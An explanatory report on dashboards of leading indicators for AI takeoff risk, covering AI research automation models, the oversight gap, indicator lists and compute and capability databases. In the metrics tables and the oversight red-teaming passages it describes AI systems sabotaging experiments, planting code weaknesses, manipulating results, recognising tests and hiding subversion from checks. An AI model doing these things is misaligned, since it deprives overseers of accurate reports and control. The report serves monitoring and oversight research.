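# Dashboards of leading indicators for AI takeoff risk

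## What takeoff risk is and what a dashboard should warn of

A takeoff is a sharp speed-up of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, trace the idea to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would lead to an "intelligence explosion". AI companies now plan for something like this, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Takeoff risk is the chance that such a speed-up happens too fast for people to understand, check and steer it. A dashboard for this risk is a set of regular measurements that would let a company, a government or outside researchers notice a takeoff early enough to respond.

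Toner and colleagues are concerned that as AI systems do more of the research, people will understand and control less of it. They also warn that faster progress leaves people less time to notice dangerous capabilities and act on them.

### How AI speeds up AI research

AI progress comes from more compute (computing power) and better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines software as everything except the hardware, including the model's design, training method, data and surrounding tools. Researchers improve software by repeatedly thinking of an idea, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI can take over parts of every step.

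So far AI has helped most with the engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short code snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and from 2025 working with agents that write and edit entire files. One employee of a leading AI company told Toner and colleagues that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Such work helps produce a better model, which can then do more of the research on its successor.

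This loop may or may not run away, and Toner and colleagues describe four courses it could take. In an explosion, AI raises research output by perhaps 20% at first, later tenfold, then a hundredfold and more. In a fizzle, AI does a growing share of the research, but further improvements become too hard to find and capabilities level off early. The third course follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science under which the steps that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole process. If AI writes the code but people still have to devise the research programmes, progress is limited by how fast people can do that. In the fourth, progress may be very rapid but keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

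A slow takeoff would give institutions years to adapt, while a fast one would fit several years of AI progress into one year or less. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that once AI can do all AI research, there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of progress into under a year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT.

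### A simple model of the feedback loop

Forethought illustrates the mechanism with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. Progress speeds up if the second doubling takes only three papers, because two researchers can write those in 1.5 months.

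The general version needs one number, r: how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Quality counts as doubled when the same compute can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when an improvement in ability is worth as much as that. Assume that AI does all the research and that compute stays fixed. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so it supplies effort twice as fast. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the change in time:

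time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last doubling

With r = 1.2, the multiplier is 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. With r = 0.8, the multiplier is 1.19, so each doubling takes about 19% more time. With r = 1, each doubling takes the same time.

Davidson and Houlden use a milder formula, 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The factor p accounts for researchers working in parallel duplicating one another's efforts, and for extra thinking achieving less when experiments do not grow along with it. Setting p = 1 gives the simple formula, and their median assumptions put p at about 0.3. The table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take under each formula if the first doubling took one month.

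| r | Change in time per doubling, p = 1 | Ten doublings, p = 1 | Ten doublings, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 24.6 months | 12.8 months |
| 1.0 | none | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months | 8.6 months |

With p at 0.3, an accelerating process and a slowing one look much alike for the first several doublings. At that stage, the starting speed matters more than whether the process is accelerating. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling would take about eleven days. Even if r stayed at 0.8, ten doublings would take about five months. A takeoff could therefore become dangerous even if progress was slowing down.

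### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is that compute for experiments is limited. AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes "hot debates" over whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop. The answer depends mainly on how much extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this matters in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Using published papers as the measure of research effort, they got central estimates above 1 in all three fields, with ranges extending well above and below 1. They then assumed that thinking can partly replace compute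 and that compute accounts for about two-thirds of the research input, which cuts every estimate to a third and puts them all below 1. If research strictly needs both thinking and compute, no value of r can sustain an explosion on fixed compute.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a median of 1.2 for r, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They began with an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, raised it to about 4 to allow for gains in ability and for improvements made after the main training run, and then lowered it in stages. They took off only a quarter for the slower growth in experiments. They acknowledge that guesswork and subjective judgement shape their results. Nobody has measured r under the conditions that matter, so a dashboard has to track its effects instead.

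The simple formula also has no upper limit, so when r is above 1, it predicts infinite progress within a finite time. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month, that time is a little over nine months. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by letting r fall as software nears its limits, which they estimate are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researchers. Training a new model can also take months, which would slow the loop unless training became faster too.

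### The four questions for a dashboard

Each assumption in the model points to something that a dashboard has to measure.

- How much of the research does AI do? The formula applies only once AI does all of it, but the danger may start sooner. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, criticised Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 for missing the possibility that research accelerates substantially before full automation.
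- How much faster is progress than in a stated earlier period, and why? Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index, which combines many tests into one number, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That was about when reasoning models arrived and companies turned to reinforcement learning, so a speed-up on its own is no proof that AI is doing the research.
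- Is anything holding progress back? Compute for experiments is the main candidate, followed by tasks that AI cannot do and the time that training takes.
- Does oversight keep up? Davidson and Houlden simulate a company that never pauses to let people understand what is happening or to check that it is safe. Whether real companies behave like that decides much of the risk.

### Leading and lagging indicators

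A leading indicator changes before the event it is meant to warn of, and a lagging indicator changes only after the event has begun. Economic growth is a lagging indicator because a takeoff would be well under way by the time it showed up in national accounts. Tests of AI's research skills can be leading indicators because a system has to be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. Records of how companies use AI generally change later than test results, but they are more direct evidence of how much research AI is doing.

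Some indicators that seem likely to give early warning may change only late in a takeoff. Toner and colleagues point out that a company might sideline its human researchers before it changes whom it hires or dismisses, so staff numbers could stay flat through the critical months. They see a similar problem with tests of the hardest research work, such as choosing a research direction, where AI may show little progress until shortly before it can do everything. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, and then to proposing them, and using that pace to estimate roughly how long the remaining steps will take.

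An indicator can also lag one event and lead another. For example, the share of a company's research done by AI lags AI's ability to do the work, but it could still give warning of a loss of oversight.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They use "oversight" to mean understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. They distinguish the oversight achieved from the capacity for it, which is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools available. A company may have excellent tools but not use them, to save time or money, so counting tools or reviewers will not measure the gap.

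Automation can widen the gap from both sides. AI systems produce more code and run more experiments per day than people do, and their errors may be harder to spot. Faster progress also raises the stakes of each decision. Meanwhile, researchers who no longer work directly on the code lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes in it. If AI agents double the amount of code in a month and reviewers read only as much as before, the gap grows even if nobody becomes less careful.

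Automation can also make oversight easier. AI agents leave extensive logs, a company can monitor them continuously in ways that human staff would not accept, and AI can help with the reviewing. Routine work that AI takes over frees people to check results, though Chan and colleagues note that they might spend the time on advancing capabilities instead. Organisations disagree about how much oversight is enough, given its cost, so Chan and colleagues track changes in the need for oversight rather than try to determine its absolute level. A dashboard can likewise report whether the oversight gap is growing without first establishing how large it is.

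### Why compute totals and benchmark scores are not enough

The most accessible figures on AI are totals of compute and scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Compute totals don't capture the rise in software quality on fixed hardware that the feedback model describes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions a small-scale example, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. Compute totals also don't show whether people or AI systems designed the experiments that used the compute. They are still worth tracking because they help show whether a shortage of compute is holding research back.

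Benchmarks come closer to the question but have their own defects. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton report why Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues against relying on them. Once models solve nearly every task, the score can rise no further and the test has to be replaced, which breaks the series. Test tasks are also tidier than real work. Chan and colleagues add that most existing benchmarks cover software engineering rather than generating and ranking research ideas. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for proposing experiments or directing research.

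Cotra also objects that companies choose when to publish scores, and usually do so when they release a model. A company could keep a much stronger model for its own research and release products only slightly better than its competitors'. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study for which METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged that these models could probably succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours or more, compared with about 12 hours for the best public models in early 2026. The range for the public figure was 5 to 61 hours, so the size of the lead is very uncertain. Cotra wants companies to publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

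### How early a warning can come

Better data would not settle every dispute. *When AI Builds AI* is based on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants disagreed widely on how likely an intelligence explosion is, and Toner and colleagues concluded that such extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

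Part of the difficulty is that each side reads the same evidence differently. If AI systems struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a limit on general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress see poor tooling that somebody will soon fix. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, those who expect fast progress see the feedback loop in AI research speeding up. The other side replies that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so progress is only approaching the next bottleneck sooner. A bottleneck that nobody has observed may not exist, or it may not have started to slow progress.

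Secrecy makes this worse. Toner and colleagues think research could accelerate enormously inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to act in the outside world.

The workshop's participants still agreed that collecting indicators would be highly valuable, and events since then support them on one point, that it is easier to notice an acceleration has started than to predict where it will end. METR examined Anthropic from the inside from August to October 2026 and, according to Globaia, estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the speed-up. METR needed internal data, unreleased models' test scores and interviews with staff for this estimate. The two camps could accept such a measurement and still disagree about what comes next. A dashboard is therefore more useful if its warnings are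 based on present conditions, such as AI doing more of the research while people check less of it, than if they depend on agreement about whether an explosion will follow.

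## Choosing the indicators

An AI company could record hundreds of numbers about its research, but many would change too late or mean too little to give a warning. A good indicator moves early, tracks something that matters, has the same definition at every company, is hard to game, takes reasonable effort to collect and will not soon reach its maximum. Hardly any indicator meets all six criteria, so a dashboard needs several with different weaknesses.

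### The six tests

A useful indicator moves early and tracks something that matters, but these requirements often conflict. Benchmark scores usually change before records of real use do, but a high score does not show that anyone relies on the AI system. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed metrics are lagging indicators, and that much of the time to intervene may have passed by the time the numbers look worrying.

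An indicator matters if it helps answer one of the dashboard's four questions: how much of the research AI does, how fast progress is, what holds progress back and whether oversight keeps up. According to Mogensen and Stockton, Ajeya Cotra would rather know the share of pull requests that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed than the share of code that AI writes, which company leaders may boast about. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and colleagues normally check it before adding it. Cotra's figure is relevant to oversight as well as automation, because it shows when people have largely left both the writing and the checking to AI.

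Indicators with the same name can have different definitions. Two companies may both report that people review their AI-written code, but one may mean a quick glance and the other a detailed audit. Each company's series can still show a trend if its definition stays fixed, but comparing or adding up the two companies' figures would be misleading.

Both companies and AI systems can distort an indicator. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention, or leave out weak test results. To protect their reputations, researchers may play down AI's part in their decisions. AI models increasingly detect tests and behave differently in them, so tests for misbehaviour can understate the problem.

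Indicators vary widely in how much they cost to collect. Personnel departments already hold staff numbers, and accountants can easily separate spending on compute from spending on salaries. A trial that compares experts working with and without AI is much more expensive, because the organisers must recruit skilled people and design tasks for them.

Saturation is a common problem with benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, saturated all of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. Indicators that track the percentage of work done by AI have the same problem. Once AI writes 98% of a company's code, that figure can barely rise, even if AI takes over much more of the research. Indicators measured in hours, or in multiples of an earlier speed, have no upper limit.

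### The fourteen metrics of Chan and colleagues

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* has the most detailed list available. Its metrics fall into four groups, based on how a company would get the data. Experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems, survey-based metrics from questions to researchers, operational metrics from records of daily work, and organisational metrics from staffing, spending and internal rules. In the table, "share" means how much of the research AI does or could do, and "pace" means how fast AI progresses.

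| Group | Metric | What it measures | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI research evaluations | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers or choosing ideas to test | Share, pace | Tasks are tidier than real research |
| Experimental | Trials against people | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Share, pace, oversight | Human participants differ from trial to trial |
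| Experimental | Oversight red-teaming | Percentage of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch | Oversight | Does not show whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Experimental | Misalignment evaluations | Tendency and ability to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Oversight | Models may recognise the test |
| Experimental | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Share, pace | Does not separate the causes of a gain |
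| Survey-based | Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Share, pace, oversight | Estimates are subjective |
| Survey-based | AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Share, oversight | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Operational | Researchers' time | Percentage of time spent on each activity | Share, oversight | Hours do not show mental effort or quality |
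| Operational | Oversight retrospectives | Percentage of AI-produced work with defects, by level of review | Oversight | Some defects stay hidden |
| Operational | Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine research | Oversight | AI systems may evade detection |
| Organisational | Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and spread of performance of researchers | Share, pace, oversight | Can stay high until automation is nearly complete |
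| Organisational | Distribution of compute | Compute used for training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Share | Market conditions also shift it |
| Organisational | Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Share | Bigger training runs also raise it |
| Organisational | AI permission lists | Actions that AI may take, and the human approval each needs | Share, oversight | Practice may differ from the rules |

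In the trials, a win for AI working alone suggests that AI could take over that kind of task. A win for the mixed team is harder to interpret. If the person mostly supervised, human supervision still improves the work. If the person and the AI worked on separate parts, the result is not evidence about supervision.

In oversight red-teaming, a company builds a sealed copy of its research environment and instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, plant hidden weaknesses in code or manipulate results. It then counts how many attempts its checks detect, which measures its capacity for oversight. To measure what happens in ordinary work, the company runs retrospectives on a random sample of AI-produced code changes, data analyses and training-run logs. For each, it records who or what reviewed the work, which defects were found, how serious they were and how long they went unnoticed. If defects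 become more common while the level of review stays the same, the need for oversight has probably grown.

Compute efficiency is a fairly direct indicator of the feedback loop, since it measures how quickly software improves. If a model reaches the same score with half the compute needed a year earlier, efficiency has doubled. But the compute needed to score 50% can fall every year while the best score any model achieves stays at 75%. Some gains also come from larger training runs, and AI's help with the research may have contributed little to those.

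Surveys are cheap, and they can cover work that no test reproduces. Chan and colleagues suggest asking how many hours a week AI saves and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. People can overstate the benefits while AI is new to them, then understate them as they get used to it and raise their standards for what counts as a real improvement. A gain may even disappear from the survey once AI has fully taken over a task and researchers no longer consider it part of their job.

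Time-tracking software could classify the activity on researchers' screens, perhaps with an AI model's help, and report how much time they spend coding, designing experiments, directing AI systems and reviewing the systems' work. A shift from doing research to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation. The software would not record time spent thinking away from the screen, such as on the way home, and employees may object to it.

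Most of the organisational metrics are easy to collect but ambiguous. Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else, so capital's share of spending is 75%. If it doubles its compute budget to train a larger model, the share rises to about 86%, even if AI does no more of the research. The distribution of compute gives a clearer signal. If the company's own AI agents use more compute while customers' use stays flat, growth in the customer business cannot explain the change.

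None of the 14 metrics directly measures what is holding progress back. Chan and colleagues recognise that if one human activity, such as setting the direction, were the last bottleneck, automating it might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. The records of compute and researchers' time help partly, since they could show that experiments are short of compute or that people are spending a growing share of their hours on one remaining step.

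### How the other lists compare

Toner and colleagues also list 14 indicators from their workshop and mark those that seem especially easy to collect or especially valuable. Three have both marks: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of the pace of AI research, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies. Three more seem valuable but harder to collect: AI's ability to handle "messy" tasks with vague goals and a lot of context, its ability to learn new facts and skills as it works, and the size and difficulty of the tasks companies hand over to it.

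Cotra considers observed productivity inside the leading AI companies the ultimate real-world measure. She also wants to know how much higher-level decision-making authority the companies give to AI. To establish cause, she favours large randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign who works with AI, and would like companies to run them when they introduce new internal tools. Her list also includes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects detailed predictions up to five years ahead from 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and forecasters with strong records, so that observers can later check whose view of AI progress was right.

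The 2025 post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, on the online forum LessWrong, is meant for people who cannot see inside the companies. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. It then describes a slow scenario and a fast one and looks for visible differences between them. In the fast scenario:

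- reasoning models improve at tasks without clear right answers
- AI agents become more reliable and harder to trick
- ordinary users, beyond the early adopters, give them longer tasks
- spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically
- there is at least one major technical breakthrough a year

All four lists include evidence from real work as well as from tests, and all give weight to how long or difficult a task AI can handle. They also treat AI's effect on AI research as central. According to the forum post, this is probably the most important question, but outsiders are unlikely to be able to see the answer. In the post's slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of the companies' researchers by 2035. METR's 2026 estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is already close to that limit.

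The lists differ most clearly on oversight. More than half of Chan and colleagues' metrics concern it, and several test it directly. Toner and colleagues include the frequency of human review, and Cotra's pull-request measure shows where human review has ended, but neither list includes a test of whether the checks work. The forum post has no indicator of oversight inside companies. A dashboard built only from that post could show rapid progress without showing whether people still understood the research.

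The lists also differ on how far to trust researchers' impressions. Toner and colleagues rate them as easy to collect and valuable, but acknowledge that they sometimes mislead. Cotra prefers trials, which seem better for measuring the speed-up because researchers can misjudge their own gains. Impressions are more useful for explaining what changed, such as which step recently stopped needing people.

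Many of the forum post's signs lack a unit or a threshold, so two observers could disagree about whether a breakthrough occurred in a given year. Others are informative only once, such as the arrival of useful agents in 2025. Toner and colleagues offer a sign that stays useful for longer, namely the kinds of work left to people. Researchers will probably remain necessary for longer if they keep finding new tasks that AI cannot do.

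### Stanford's choice of economic measures

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) took almost the opposite approach with its Takeoff Tracker, launched in June 2026 and since renamed the Transformation Tracker. According to the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the tracker follows direct measures of economic impact instead of "more leading, speculative indicators". The lab used "takeoff" to mean explosive economic growth driven by AI, rather than a speed-up of AI progress. In this scenario, machines and software replace labour so well that accumulating more of them is enough to make the economy grow.

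The approach comes from a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who asked whether the economy was nearing a "singularity", a point after which improvements in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. He proposed six signs:

- capital can readily replace labour
- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
- capital is growing relative to output
- information technology is a growing share of capital
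- more productivity growth is missing from standard economic accounts

Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that the singularity was not near. Researchers at Stanford kept his signs for productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology. They left out the first and last signs on his list because consistent, up-to-date estimates are hard to obtain. They also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it might rise while companies build data centres, then fall once each machine produces more.

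The tracker has 12 measures for the United States. The update of 1 July 2026 gave these readings:

| Evidence of transformation | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity, in total factor productivity and in energy consumption; capital's share along the supply chain, for electronics and for the highest-scoring industry |

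Total factor productivity is output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The supply-chain measures calculate how much of each dollar spent on a product pays for capital rather than labour, counting every supplier. If that share reached 100%, machines could in effect make more machines without human work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no decisive evidence of transformation overall. At the launch, seven measures were neutral, including real interest rates, while three were mild and two were strong.

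To score a measure, the researchers fit a trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997. They then simulate the range of values to expect if the measure had stayed around its 2010 level. An average over the past year at or above the 95th percentile of that range counts as strong evidence. An average from the 80th percentile up to the 95th counts as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th counts as contradictory. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each measure would have roughly a one-in-five chance of scoring mild or strong. Six of the 12 measures did so in July, compared with the two or three expected on average by chance.

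Those six are weaker evidence than they appear, because a measure can score highly merely by continuing an old trend, as both strong readings do. The researchers chose this rule because they regard a persistent trend as evidence in itself, but a high score does not show that AI is the cause. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that workers' share reached its low before any AI boom had begun, and that the economist Gregory Daco thinks recent productivity gains also predate AI. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far.

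The tracker nevertheless does well on several of the six tests. Its data are public and cheap to obtain, they go back decades, and AI companies cannot easily distort them. The researchers also rescale the percentage measures so that they have no ceiling. On the new scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%, because each roughly doubles the ratio of capital to everything else. And if AI does transform the economy, the effects must eventually appear in these numbers. That matters because, as Toner and colleagues point out, AI that can automate AI research may still need a lot of new data or trial and error before it has large effects elsewhere.

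Relying on economic growth reduces warning time because growth is a lagging indicator, and averaging it over a year adds a further delay. If growth doubled from 2% to 4%, the one-year average would still be only about 2.8% five months later. In the slowing scenario from Davidson and Houlden's model, software quality doubles about ten times in those five months.

Some of the economic measures could move sooner. Real interest rates may rise in advance because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Investment in computing equipment may also rise early, because companies have to install the equipment before they can use it. Both can also change for reasons unrelated to takeoff. Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, has warned against relying on lagging indicators of AI's effects, and his team runs a dashboard of monthly payroll data to find earlier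 signs in the job market. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports falling employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, though economists dispute the cause. This signal concerns AI's effects on jobs in general, so it cannot show whether AI research is accelerating. Economic measures are best used to confirm that a takeoff has reached the wider economy, and a dashboard for takeoff risk needs other indicators to warn of it.

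### A shortlist of eight indicators

The following eight cover all four questions and combine early signs with direct evidence from inside companies.

| Indicator | Unit | Update interval | Reason for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of the best internal model on research tasks | Hours of human work, at 50% and 80% success | Three months | Moves before companies hand over the work |
| Pull requests that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed | Percentage of accepted requests | One month | Shows people leaving both the writing and the checking |
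| Distribution of compute | Percentage for training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Three months | Shows work moving to AI and any squeeze on experiments |
| Researchers' time | Percentage of hours per activity | One month | Shows which steps still need people |
| Compute needed for fixed performance | Percentage fall per year | Three months | Measures the software progress that drives the feedback loop |
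| Uplift in controlled trials | Output with AI divided by output without it | Six months | Separates AI's effect from other causes |
| Sabotage attempts caught in tests | Percentage of attempts | Three months, and before internal use of a new model | Tests oversight before a real attempt |
| Serious defects in AI-produced work | Number per 100 sampled outputs, by level of review | One month | Tracks the oversight gap most directly |

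Cotra proposed the three-month interval for test scores, and the other intervals are matters of judgement. These intervals suit the present pace better than a full takeoff. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, the doubling time starts at eleven days, so nearly three doublings could pass between monthly updates. If progress sped up, companies could update measures they can automate, such as the pull-request count, weekly or daily, but they could not run controlled trials that often because people need time to complete the tasks.

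Two of the indicators will need maintenance. Testers must keep adding longer tasks, or the time horizon will become impossible to estimate. The pull-request figure will approach 100%, but a dashboard can rescale it, as Stanford does, to show a fall in the human share from 2% to 1% as a halving.

The list excludes headcount, which may change too late, and capital's share of research spending, which changes for too many other reasons. It also excludes counts of real subversion incidents, although every serious incident deserves investigation. A falling count could mean either that AI systems are behaving better or that they have become better at hiding subversion.

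A company could introduce the eight indicators in stages. Chan and colleagues rate research evaluations as highly feasible, and the compute measures as moderately to highly feasible. Sabotage tests and defect records take longer to set up because they require a realistic copy of the research environment and a way to label which work came from AI. Until those are ready, a company can keep an up-to-date list of what its AI systems are allowed to do without human approval.

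## Using existing databases for compute, efficiency and cost

Public databases already hold much of the data a dashboard needs on computing power, prices and the abilities of released models. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, which lets anyone download and reuse its data. The databases have much less information about what happens inside AI companies, where a takeoff would begin.

### What the databases contain

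The largest database, Epoch AI's *AI Models*, covers more than 3,500 machine-learning models from 1950 to the present. Where possible, it gives each model's size, amount of training data and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Epoch AI aims to include models that set a record on a recognised benchmark, gathered over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users or were historically important. An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand. Major releases should appear within two weeks.

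In its public databases, Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips manufacturers sell, who owns them and how much computing power each leading developer uses. It also records companies' revenue, funding and staff numbers, and tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits.

Data centre records can be used to forecast furthest ahead, because a site that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Many of the sites that will open in 2028 are therefore already visible. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), the largest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. It has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

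The Stanford AI Index is an annual report that gathers figures on AI research, performance, investment and policy. It cites Epoch AI's research, so its compute figures may not independently confirm Epoch's. It also comes out too rarely to give early warning, since the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold between editions at the current rate. The Index is more useful as background and for checking a dashboard's older entries.

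### Current growth rates

The table combines the November 2026 rates with the best available error ranges, some of which come from earlier estimates.

| Quantity | Rate of change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | Grows 5× a year (90% interval: 4× to 6×) | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training frontier models | Grows 3.5× a year | Current trend |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Grows 2.5× a year | Since 2024 |
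| Chip performance per dollar | Grows 1.49× a year | Since 2023 |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Rises 14 points a year | Since September 2024 |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed capability | Falls about 6× a year (range: 1× to 50×) | Estimate of December 2025 |
| Price of a fixed level of performance | Falls 9× to 900× a year, depending on the level | Undated estimate |

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave a slightly higher rate for the index, 15.5 points a year (90% interval 13 to 18). The newer figure lies inside that interval, so the difference is not evidence of a slowdown.

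The hardware figures are roughly consistent. If spending on a training run grows 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before, compute should grow about 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold trend. But training compute is growing faster than the supply of new chips. Over three years, fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by 125, while 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies quarterly chip sales by about 16. Developers can close the gap for a while by training for longer or by giving one run a larger share of their chips, but both have limits. A dashboard that plots the two series together would show whether hardware is starting to slow progress.

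A dashboard should give the date of every figure. For example, an undated overview by Epoch AI still lists a site with the computing power of 700,000 H100s as the largest in the world, even though that site is less than half the size of Colossus 2.

### How to estimate training compute

Developers often keep the training compute of their best models secret. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to work it out.

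The preferred method is to count the operations. For a typical language model, the formula is:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a single pass through 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula includes only the active parameters.

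The second method estimates training compute from the hardware used and the training time. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can perform up to 125 trillion operations a second, but training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of that. At 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

If a company publishes neither a model's design nor its hardware, researchers can estimate the model's compute from its benchmark scores. They fit a curve to the scores of models with known compute and find the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. If the company is more efficient and needs only a third of the compute to reach that score, the estimate will be three times too high. Epoch AI reduces this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also warns researchers not to use these estimates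 to study how compute affects scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

Each record has a confidence label. "Confident" means that the true value probably lies within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 30. For a speculative estimate of 3 × 10^26 operations, that range is about 10^25 to 9 × 10^27. GPT-4's record is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. A dashboard should show these labels, or at least draw speculative points differently, because a chart can make a guess look as reliable as a published figure.

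### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Compute is an input, so a dashboard also needs a measure of what the models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the saturation of single benchmarks by combining many of them into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and apply it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

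They give each model a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which describes how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one a unit below scores 27%. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above scores 88%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

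A common capability scale makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. If models A and B score 27% and 73% on an old benchmark with a slope of 1, B is two units ahead of A. If B scores 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope and a newer model, C, scores 73%, C is two units ahead of B and four ahead of A.

The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored about 2.7 on the original scale and 150 on the current one, so a model at 150 is not 50% better than a model at 100. GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

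Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval spans about seven points, or half a year of progress at the current rate, so one impressive release is not enough to show that the pace has changed.

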